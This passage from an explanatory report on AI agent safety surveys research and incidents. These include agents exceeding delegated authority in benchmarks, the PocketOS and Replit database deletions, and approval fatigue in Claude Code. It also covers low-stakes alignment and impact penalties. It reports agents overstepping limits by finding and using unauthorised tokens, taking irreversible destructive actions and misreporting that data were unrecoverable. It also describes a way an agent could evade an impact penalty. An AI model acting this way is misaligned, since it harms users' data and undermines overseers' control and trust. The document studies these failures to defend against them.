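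Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not sabotage the rival in any of 100 runs. Those runs came from separate small tests, and about 20 of them appear not to have listed sabotage as an option, so the total is weaker evidence than it looks. The newer models still behaved much better than older ones. In the most tempting version of one test, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each overstepped in nine runs out of ten, and the newer models never did.

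The newer models' reasons for refusing are less reassuring. They mentioned harm or unfairness to the other agent in about 88 per cent of their refusals, but whose work it was in only about 28 per cent. A model that refuses because of harm or unfairness may still overstep when nobody seems likely to get hurt. Opus 5.5 may also have behaved well because it recognised the test.

### Power that an agent does not need

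Kanchi's agents had a rival to beat, but agents also use more power than they need without one. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 544 tasks, each with six tools. Three tools had narrow powers and three had broad ones, and any one of the six was enough for the task. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent could use a tool that only read the calendar or one that also opened the user's email and files. Six of the 11 models used a needlessly broad tool in more than 30 per cent of tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10 per cent.

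Agents used broad tools more often after setbacks. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only five tasks, but in 13 tasks it switched to a broad tool after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two. The narrow tools had failed because of temporary faults such as a lost connection, so the agent had no good reason to think it needed more power. Nobody had told these agents to avoid the broad tools, so using one was careless rather than disobedient. But with a broad tool, any later mistake could affect more of the user's data.

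*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that obstacles had a similar effect, but the overall rates were much lower. The study gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually banned. The models took the shortcut in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rate in the simulated bank was 85 per cent, but there the requests themselves pushed the model towards the limit.

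The researchers then changed one condition at a time. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect: models took a shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4. In one of these tasks, a team was running out of cloud-computing credit. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team without the finance department's approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Allowing the shortcut raised its use by 6.2 percentage points, but when the permitted shortcut was also useless, its use fell by 7.6 points. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. Permission seems to matter mainly when the agent can gain something from the shortcut, and it has more to gain when the official procedure is blocked.

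### Exceeding delegated scope in varied work

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested agents on a much wider range of work. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases of agents doing more than their users had authorised. Their opening example closely resembles what happened in Summer Yue's inbox.

For each task, the researchers wrote down the instruction, what would count as finishing and which actions would exceed the user's authorisation. In one task, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but not post from the user's account. In one run, the agent posted sensitive code in a reply and then reported the correct fix. The software never blocked the unauthorised action, and the agent could always finish the task without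 it.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four recent models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools). These 24 combinations produced 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their delegated scope in 19.2 per cent of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across combinations. Agents were about as likely to exceed their scope when they completed the task (19.1 per cent of those runs), so completion was not evidence that an agent had stayed within scope.

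The researchers write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them, which is true of tasks like these but probably not of ordinary use. They started from cases in which agents had already gone wrong, and every task includes some pressure to overstep. On the other hand, each run lasted at most about five minutes, so the researchers could not observe problems that develop over days. Agents may also have overstepped in ways the researchers had not listed.

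Thinking for longer did not help on average, as agents overstepped in 19.3 per cent of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. Individual models changed slightly. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less often at high effort, falling from 17.0 to 13.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent.

Agents were also not much more careful when overstepping would do direct harm. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs when the unauthorised action would harm safety or privacy and in 20.8 per cent when it would not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the formula for expected harm, r stays roughly the same as L rises, so greater care does not offset the greater harm.

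In another set of matched tasks, agents overstepped even without an attacker. They did so in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an approved procedure with tedious extra steps, and in 17.6 per cent of runs when the pressure came from malicious instructions planted in the material.

The researchers repeated 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness. In 24.3 per cent of these sets of three, the agent overstepped at least once. If each run had an independent chance of about 19 per cent of an overstep, the figure would be nearly half. Each agent therefore seems to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. Rerunning a task that an agent has passed is little help in finding the tasks it would fail, so a tester learns more by trying different tasks.

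### Does asking the user help?

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that developers could prevent many oversteps by making agents ask more often, because the agents decided for themselves when to ask. A cautious agent may both ask more and overstep less, without the questions causing the restraint. Some tasks may also have limits that are easy to notice, and noticing a limit could lead an agent both to ask about it and to respect it.

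The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work, but those adjustments can't remove differences between individual tasks of the same type. The order of events is also a problem, because in 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after it had first overstepped, too late for a question to prevent that overstep.

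An experiment that made randomly chosen agents ask before taking doubtful actions would give a better answer. It would also need real users, because people often approve an agent's requests out of habit, whereas the simulated user in AuthorizationBench refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed.

### Ability, permission and authorisation

An agent's skills, tools and permissions determine what it can do, and restricting any of them can make an unwanted action impossible. The agent often has to infer what it is authorised to do from a short instruction. Stating the authorisation more clearly may make the agent less likely to take an unwanted action, but the action remains possible.

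Telling an agent clearly what it is authorised to do can greatly reduce actions outside its task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was authorised to do. Removing the statement raised the rate of actions outside the task from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent, though the agent's abilities were the same. Without such a statement, agents may assume they are allowed to use whatever they can reach. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests because it wrongly believed that everything it could reach was part of the exercise.

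Asking an agent whether it should take a described action may not show whether it will respect the limits of its authority when it acts. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared ten models' answers to such questions with what they did when carrying out the same tasks with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when acting than when judging a proposed action. For one model the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. Some of the drop may be harmless, because a model that chooses its own action can pick a milder one that needs no approval, such as moving a file to the trash instead of permanently deleting it.

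The answers were also unstable. Pochampally asked the same questions in five equivalent formats, and the share of cases in which one model chose to act changed by as much as 52.5 percentage points. An answer that depends this much on the format of the question is a poor basis for predicting what the model will do when nobody asks.

Yet when the models only had to judge whether to take an action, they kept strictly to what the user had delegated. If the user's instruction no longer asked for the action, the share of cases in which they would take it fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. By contrast, the four models in AuthorizationBench overstepped in about a fifth of runs while carrying out tasks. The tasks differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but one plausible explanation of the gap is that a test question points the model to the doubtful action. During a task, the model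 itself has to identify which of many steps needs approval while also working to finish the job.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six leading models they tested sometimes refused a harmful request in text while using a tool to carry it out in the same run. Developers have trained and tested refusals mostly in text, and that training does not fully carry over to tool use.

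The owner of a mailbox can therefore test whether a model would delete messages without approval by giving it the deletion tool in a copy of the mailbox, making some of the permitted steps fail, and recording every deletion it attempts, including those the software blocks. The owner will learn little by only asking the model whether it would ever do this.

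## Claude Code: an agent in a bounded digital workspace

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. Programmers make copies of their work every day, and an agent can safely make mistakes in such a copy, while most mailbox owners would find one troublesome to set up. This helps explain why software became the first large job for AI agents. Software accounted for nearly half of the actions that Anthropic sampled for its February 2026 study of agents, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

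Software teams built most of the safeguards long before AI agents existed, to protect projects from human mistakes. A version-control program such as Git stores a project's history as a series of saved states, so a programmer can see which lines changed and restore an earlier state. Programmers usually work on separate copies, and colleagues review the changes before adding them to the main version. Automated tests run the code and often report within seconds whether it still works, so an agent can try again without waiting for a person. Tests help people catch errors and version history helps them undo the damage, so both raise c, the share of errors caught and undone in time.

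Other professions have fewer safeguards like tests and version control. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Even in software, tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and Git can't recover work that nobody saved to its history.

### What makes a digital job bounded

A digital job is bounded if the agent has limited resources, somebody can restore whatever it changes, and it cannot reach outside systems. Each condition lowers the trust the job demands in a different way.

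A limit on resources caps the number of actions, which is N × A in the formula. An agent that errs once in 1,000 actions and must stop after 200 will average at most 0.2 errors per job, even if the job goes badly. *Agent Contracts* (2026) formally specifies such limits. Its contracts define the inputs, outputs and tools, a budget, time limits, the criteria for success, and events that end the job whether or not the agent has finished. The budget is separate from the input because a short request can lead to a lot of work.

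An agent's errors do less damage when its workspace can be restored. If an agent ruins a copy of a project, the programmer can throw the copy away and lose only the work done in it. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which software reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits inside the project folder skip this review because programmers can inspect them later through version control.

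Restoring the project doesn't help if information has left it. If an agent posts a customer list on a public website, resetting the project leaves the list online. An agent with no network connection can't post the list, and it can't read malicious instructions on web pages either. But it could still destroy the only copy of somebody's work, so the workspace needs to be both isolated and restorable.

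The bounds also protect people only while the work stays inside them. A security flaw in new code does no harm in the copy, but it could do serious harm once the company runs that code for its customers. So even in a well-bounded workspace, the agent needs to be more trustworthy if the review before release is likely to miss such flaws.

All three conditions reduce exposure. Their effect on propensity is less clear, and tight limits could raise it, because models in the previous section's workplace experiments took many more banned shortcuts when the official procedure was blocked. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar case inside the company. Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it.

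### Drexler's services and the pressure on their bounds

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed organising even the most advanced AI as a large collection of services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Many earlier writers had imagined a single, very capable agent pursuing open-ended goals. In Drexler's proposal, one service might translate documents, another might design machine parts, and others might develop new services as people asked for them. Together, the services could do any task that a general agent could.

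Drexler had several reasons to think this would be safer. An agent with an open-ended goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it achieve more later. A service that has to translate a document by noon gains nothing from either. Competition would also keep services narrow, since computing costs money and developers would remove abilities that didn't help with the task. Drexler compared such a service to a racing car, which can't carry a busload of passengers. Developers could also constrain a service without understanding how it works inside by controlling what enters and leaves it, because a system can't use or pass on information it doesn't have.

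Drexler's argument about narrowness no longer holds up well. He expected services to need broad knowledge of the world, but wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route. Today's language models can do both, and Claude brings all its other abilities to every coding job. A coding agent is now limited mostly by its workspace and instructions, and if the workspace has a gap, the model may have the skill to get through it.

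Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) objected on different grounds, arguing that powerful services would be hard to make safe and weak ones would be hard to combine into a competitor to a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his post, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. A service that coordinated all the others would need broad knowledge and might have to run for a very long time, so it would no longer be bounded in the way Drexler wanted. Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process once human involvement no longer improved the results.

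Drexler conceded that people will want systems that plan and act in the world. But he thought the pressure to hand strategic decisions to them would be weak, because speed matters less for those decisions and people can evaluate advice before following it.

Coding agents provide some evidence for both views. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent operating software (including deploying, configuring and monitoring it) rose from 14 to 21 per cent. A fix can stay in a separate copy of the code until somebody reviews it, but deploying software can immediately change what customers are using. This is the kind of pressure on the bounds that Ngo's objection predicts. But people still made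 about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it, which is close to the division of labour that Drexler expected.

The bounds also get in the way of useful work. A task that needs the network can't run in full isolation, and somebody has to configure each new ability the agent is allowed to use. Users who have to approve every step "can't kick off a large task and walk away", as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* puts it.

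### How much freedom users give Claude Code

Anthropic's February study measured how long Claude Code works in a single turn, which ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

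The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks. If so, exposure can grow without any change in the model. But the length of a turn is only a rough guide to unattended time, because a user may watch the whole turn or return hours after it ends.

Experienced users gave Claude more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, which rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic explains that experienced users stop approving each action and instead monitor the work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

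That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who trusted agents from the start may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Monitoring also protects users only if they interrupt before the damage happens.

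The finding that only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible doesn't show what share of jobs is risky. It covers single actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, and a job can contain many actions. If every job took 100 actions and irreversible ones occurred at random, about 55 per cent of jobs (1 − 0.992^100) would include at least one. In practice, irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. Long coding jobs also contribute many more actions to the sample than an agent that sends one email, so they have more influence on the figure.

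Judging actions one at a time can also miss a dangerous sequence. Deleting a file may be reversible while a backup exists, and deleting the backup may seem harmless while the file exists, but doing both destroys the data. Claude made all these judgements, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. When they checked its labels on other data, they found Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The study also covers only one company's models.

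### Approval as a substitute for trust

If an agent isn't trustworthy enough to act alone, its user can make it ask permission first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well this works with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. In August 2026, each person supervised a scripted assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

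One group decided on every action. In another group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | Overreach that went ahead | Requests per person | Average time spent |
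|---|---|---|---|
| The user, on every action | 40% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| A model, which referred doubtful actions to the user | 46% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| The user, through rules set in advance | 60% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

People who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. The model's warnings were accurate, but people still approved nearly half of the overreaching actions it referred to them. Rules did worst because people mostly avoided firm decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and users approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

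These figures probably overstate how often approval failed. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't require it, but a user may be happy to have it done. In the group that decided on every action, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. Excluding that call, about 32 per cent of the overreach in that group still went ahead. More direct evidence that people approved things they didn't want comes from the group with rules, where 56 requests concerned overreaching actions that the same person had said beforehand the assistant should never take. People approved 24 of them. No real money or data was at risk, so people might be more careful in real life, although they might also become careless after weeks of requests.

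Programmers may do even worse. In Anthropic's August 2026 tests of auto mode, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and at some point the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of them refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

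The highest tolerable error rate is proportional to 1 / (1 − c), where c is the share of bad actions caught. If an approval step catches 13.6 per cent of bad actions and nothing else catches any, the agent can err only about 1.16 times as often as it could with no check. With Yan's 60 per cent, it can err 2.5 times as often, and with 89 per cent about nine times. On these numbers, requiring a person to approve every action is a poor substitute for a trustworthy agent.

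Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. In real use, among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weak because users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work, and the flagged sessions are not typical. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers depend on.

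People seem to pay attention when the decision is substantial. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of requests to take a single action but reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans. A bounded workspace can help because the agent doesn't need permission for changes that are easy to undo. The user then sees fewer requests and has more time for the ones that would take the agent outside the workspace.

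### How boundaries fail

An agent may cross a boundary because it is wrong about where the boundary lies. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a project), and it started deleting branches on a remote server when the user may have meant only those on their own computer. In other examples, an agent mistakes a shared system for a test system. The command may be almost identical in both, but an error in the shared system can do far more harm. Software that blocks access to the shared system protects it even when the agent is confused, while an instruction to stay in the test system does not. A workspace is therefore not really bounded if it contains a working password for a live system.

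Agents also cross boundaries by taking more initiative than the user wanted. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes one in which an agent uploaded an engineer's login token for the code-hosting site GitHub to an internal computing cluster, and another in which an agent tried to alter a live database.

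## The PocketOS deletion: when an action cannot be undone

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be gone too.

The two fullest accounts come from people with opposing interests. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion, when he still believed three months of data were lost. He blamed Cursor and Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* a few days later, after Railway had recovered the data. They agree on the main events but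 differ about Railway's passwords and backups.

### How the agent reached the live database

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system that programmers use for testing. It found a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that lets one program send commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent one command, which Railway's software carried out without a confirmation step, and the volume turned out to hold the live data. Because the agent could read this token, it could change the live system from a staging environment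 that had looked isolated.

Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single project and environment, but conceded that the easiest way to set one up produced a token with more access than the work required. But a narrower token might not have helped. The project tokens he described limit where a program can act, but he didn't mention any limit on which commands it can send there. A token for managing the live system's domains might also have been able to delete its data.

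When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also listed the safety rules it had broken. Language models can write a plausible explanation of an action without access to what caused it, so this may not be the confession Crane takes it for. The guess fits the events, since the agent had been working in staging. But the agent had also searched for a password that nobody had given it for the job, so a mistake about the volume explains only part of what happened.

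The credential problem may have raised propensity, as blocked procedures did in the workplace experiments described earlier. The powerful token and immediate deletion raised exposure because they let one bad decision destroy the company's main records.

### What Railway could restore

According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping the volume would delete them. His latest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

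Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quoted Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper gave the same figure, measured from when he connected with Crane. But Crane had waited much longer. He had alerted Cooper on X on Friday and got a reply, yet more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware described the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explained that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable. He didn't say which backup Railway had used, so Crane may have been right about the ones in the volume.

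Whether the agent's deletion could be undone depended on how it sent the command. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. An agent could make the same mistake just as often, but the owner would have two days to cancel the deletion. In the formula for expected harm, the delay raises c. It would have helped Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes, but not an owner who was away for more than two days.

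Restoring the database recovered the deleted data but could not undo the disruption the rental firms had already faced on Saturday. If a two-day outage costs a company 5,000 dollars a day, then L, the cost of an error, is 10,000 dollars even if every record is recovered.

With other actions, undoing the action does less to undo its consequences. An email system may let the sender withdraw a message, but a customer who has already read it still knows what it said. The owner of a leaked file can remove it from a website but can't remove the copies that strangers have made. If the file contained a password, changing the password can make the leak nearly harmless. Leaked medical records have no similar remedy, and deaths caused by lethal force can't be reversed at all.

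### Two other reports of lost data

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry records that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software, and after Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. The agent then told him that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier state. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked after all.

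The agent's false statement that the data were unrecoverable could have done more damage than the deletion, because an owner who believes it may stop trying to recover them. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or had no information about the recovery options. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a planning-only mode for the agent.

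A third case probably didn't involve AI. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated a Swedish newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that an agent had deleted the finished edit of a series weeks before its premiere. Four days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so editors could re-edit the series, but the premiere moved to 2027.

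In all three cases, the first reports were wrong about something important. Early claims that an agent has permanently destroyed something therefore deserve some caution, both about the agent's role and about whether the loss is permanent.

### Low-stakes alignment

The PocketOS deletion is a good test of an idea that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2021. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They then care only about how the system behaves on average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

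Suppose a model files newsletters, and it misfiles some when the senders adopt a new format. The owner corrects the mistakes, the developer trains the model on the corrections, and the errors stop. The model didn't need to handle the new format correctly the first time, because a few misfiled newsletters do almost no harm.

Retraining helps only if the developer has a good objective, meaning a way of scoring decisions that matches what people want. With a bad objective, more training makes the model better at the wrong thing. Christiano argues that when the stakes are low, a good objective is roughly all developers need. They can set aside the problem of making a model behave well in new situations, since training will correct it once those situations arise.

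His formal version considers a system that makes T decisions in a row. Let U_t(y) be the total value people can expect if the system makes decision y at step t and is perfectly aligned from then on. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change this value. Let k be the delay before training takes effect, counted in decisions. The goal is for the system to fall short of an aligned one by no more than a constant multiple of:

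ρ × k × √T

Suppose the constant is 1, a decision can cost at most 1 dollar, training takes effect after 100 decisions, and the system makes a million decisions. The total shortfall is then at most 1 × 100 × √1,000,000 = 100,000 dollars, or ten cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most a million dollars, or one cent per decision. The limit per decision falls because √T grows more slowly than T, the number of decisions.

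The argument for this limit starts by separating the damage done at each step. Because U_t assumes perfect behaviour afterwards, the damage at step t is the value of the aligned choice minus the value of the actual one:

U_t(aligned choice) − U_t(actual choice)

The value left after the actual choice at one step equals the value of making the aligned choice at the next. So when the differences in value between the aligned and actual choices are added up over all steps, the intermediate values cancel and leave the total shortfall. For convex problems, a mathematically simple class, a standard result in learning theory shows that training on each decision in turn keeps this sum within a multiple of √T.

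Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so Christiano has no proof for the systems people use. He expects a similar result to hold if training can find an aligned model about as easily as a misaligned one. He also grants that nobody can calculate U_t exactly, because it can take years to find out whether some decisions were right.

### What the deletion breaks

The deletion violates the assumption that ρ is small. If one decision can cost a million dollars instead of one dollar, the limit in the first example rises from 100,000 dollars to 100 billion. That is 100,000 dollars per decision, which is useless as a guarantee. Training on the PocketOS case might make another deletion less likely, but it couldn't have helped Crane's customers on Saturday.

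Speed matters as much as severity because the limit depends on ρ multiplied by k. Suppose people need a day to notice a problem and retrain the system. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day has a k of 1,000, and one that makes 100,000 has a k of 100,000. Over the same number of decisions, the faster agent's limit is a hundred times higher, just as it would be if each error could do a hundred times as much damage. A system whose individual errors do little damage can therefore be in a high-stakes situation if it works fast enough. At PocketOS, a single command did the damage in nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to intervene, let alone retrain the model.

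Whether stakes are low also depends on who bears the loss. A developer with millions of users might regard one deleted database as a rare error and a useful training example. Crane had only one database, and the agent's good average performance for other customers did not help him.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano points out that AI systems could still cause great harm through thousands of changes, each too small to matter on its own and hard for people to understand.

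### Destructive actions in successful runs

Agents can also take destructive actions that retraining would never correct, because the objective doesn't measure them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs on tests of programming, computer use and scientific data analysis. Of the runs that the tests scored as solved, between 3 and 14 included an irreversible, destructive action. The count is a range because the two AI models that judged the runs disagreed.

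In one of them, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. The agent finished building the project, so the run counted as a success. Training the agent on that score would have rewarded the deletion.

The researchers found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, successful or not. None was necessary for the task, 75 per cent were irreversible, and in 97 per cent of cases the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. A simple search for dangerous commands missed 77 per cent of them, so somebody had to read the whole run to find those.

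Sixty-five such actions is a small number for 2,518 runs, and most of the runs came from models released in 2025. The finding still matters for propensity. Many of these actions came late in long runs, when the agent was under pressure from a shortage of memory or disk space, so an agent that is safe for the first hour may become more dangerous as its resources run low.

### How often agents fail to ask

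An agent that asked before every irreversible step would give its user a chance to prevent such losses. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied how agents disappoint the people who delegate work to them. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to pick out 6,623 descriptions of failures. In 276 of these (4.2 per cent), an agent had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Only 81 (1.2 per cent) were complaints that an agent had asked when it should have carried on.

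The 4.2 per cent is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail to ask per task. It also isn't comparable with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8 per cent of tool calls were irreversible, which counts actions whether or not anyone minded them. The 4.2 per cent may be too high, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a delay. But it could also be too low, because the language model missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a sample of posts, and users can't complain about steps they never noticed.

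Unnoticed steps may be a large part of the problem. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated how serious 23 kinds of failure were and how easy they were to notice. Users tended to rate the more serious kinds as harder to notice, and they rated failing to ask before a consequential step as both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 users rated each kind, and some had never experienced it, so the ratings are partly impressions of what would be hard to notice.

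The users' most common long-term remedy for failures of all kinds was to change the agent's instructions, but the PocketOS agent already had instructions against destructive actions. Crane concluded that services should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would probably have saved his database, but people who receive many such requests may approve them out of habit, as the testers of Claude Code often did. A 48-hour delay doesn't require anyone to be paying attention when the request arrives.

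### Making agents prefer reversible actions

Researchers have also tried to make agents prefer actions they can undo, usually by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward whenever an action changes too much. It is difficult to define "too much" without listing everything people would mind losing.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability in 2018. It compares the situations an agent could still bring about after an action with those it could have brought about by doing nothing. Suppose a robot has to cross a room and a box is in the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the robot can't get it out again. If the robot could have produced ten arrangements of the room before the push and only four after it, the penalty is:

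(10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6

The full measure also depends on how long it takes to reach each arrangement. A longer route that leaves the box where the robot can push it back has a much smaller penalty. If the penalty has enough weight, the robot takes the longer route.

The result depends on what "doing nothing" means. In one test, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall and break unless the agent takes it off, and the agent earns a reward for saving it. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, the vase is broken in the comparison world. The agent can then collect its reward and reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The measure still counts only lost options, so an agent that disables its own off-switch isn't penalized, because it loses no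 options by doing so.

Alexander Turner and colleagues addressed this weakness in 2019 with attainable utility preservation. Their agent has a set of side goals, which can be chosen at random, and pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them, for better or worse:

penalty = sum over the side goals of |score attainable after acting − score attainable after waiting|

Suppose a robot has two side goals, stacking boxes and standing by the window. If it waits, it can still score 10 on the first and 6 on the second. Pushing a box into the corner lowers the first score to 2, so the penalty is |2 − 10| + |6 − 6| = 8. Disabling the off-switch raises the scores to 12 and 7, because nobody can then interrupt the robot, so the penalty is |12 − 10| + |7 − 6| = 3. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid gaining power as well as losing options.

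Stuart Armstrong found a way for an agent to avoid this penalty. The agent could build a helper that pursues the main goal while keeping the agent's own abilities exactly as they would have been if the agent had waited. The helper could change the world enormously while the agent's penalty stayed close to zero.

Neither measure would necessarily have saved PocketOS. Both depend on the agent's predictions of what its actions will do, and this agent apparently expected to delete a test volume that the company could easily replace. A penalty based on that belief would have been small. The measures also focus on what the agent can still do, so an agent that sends a customer a damaging email might receive almost no penalty, because its own options are nearly unchanged. Railway's 48-hour delay would have worked even though the agent was wrong about what it was deleting.

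## OpenAI's long-running research model: how time adds risk

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, but other problems appear only when an agent works for much longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes some that the company found while its staff were using an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

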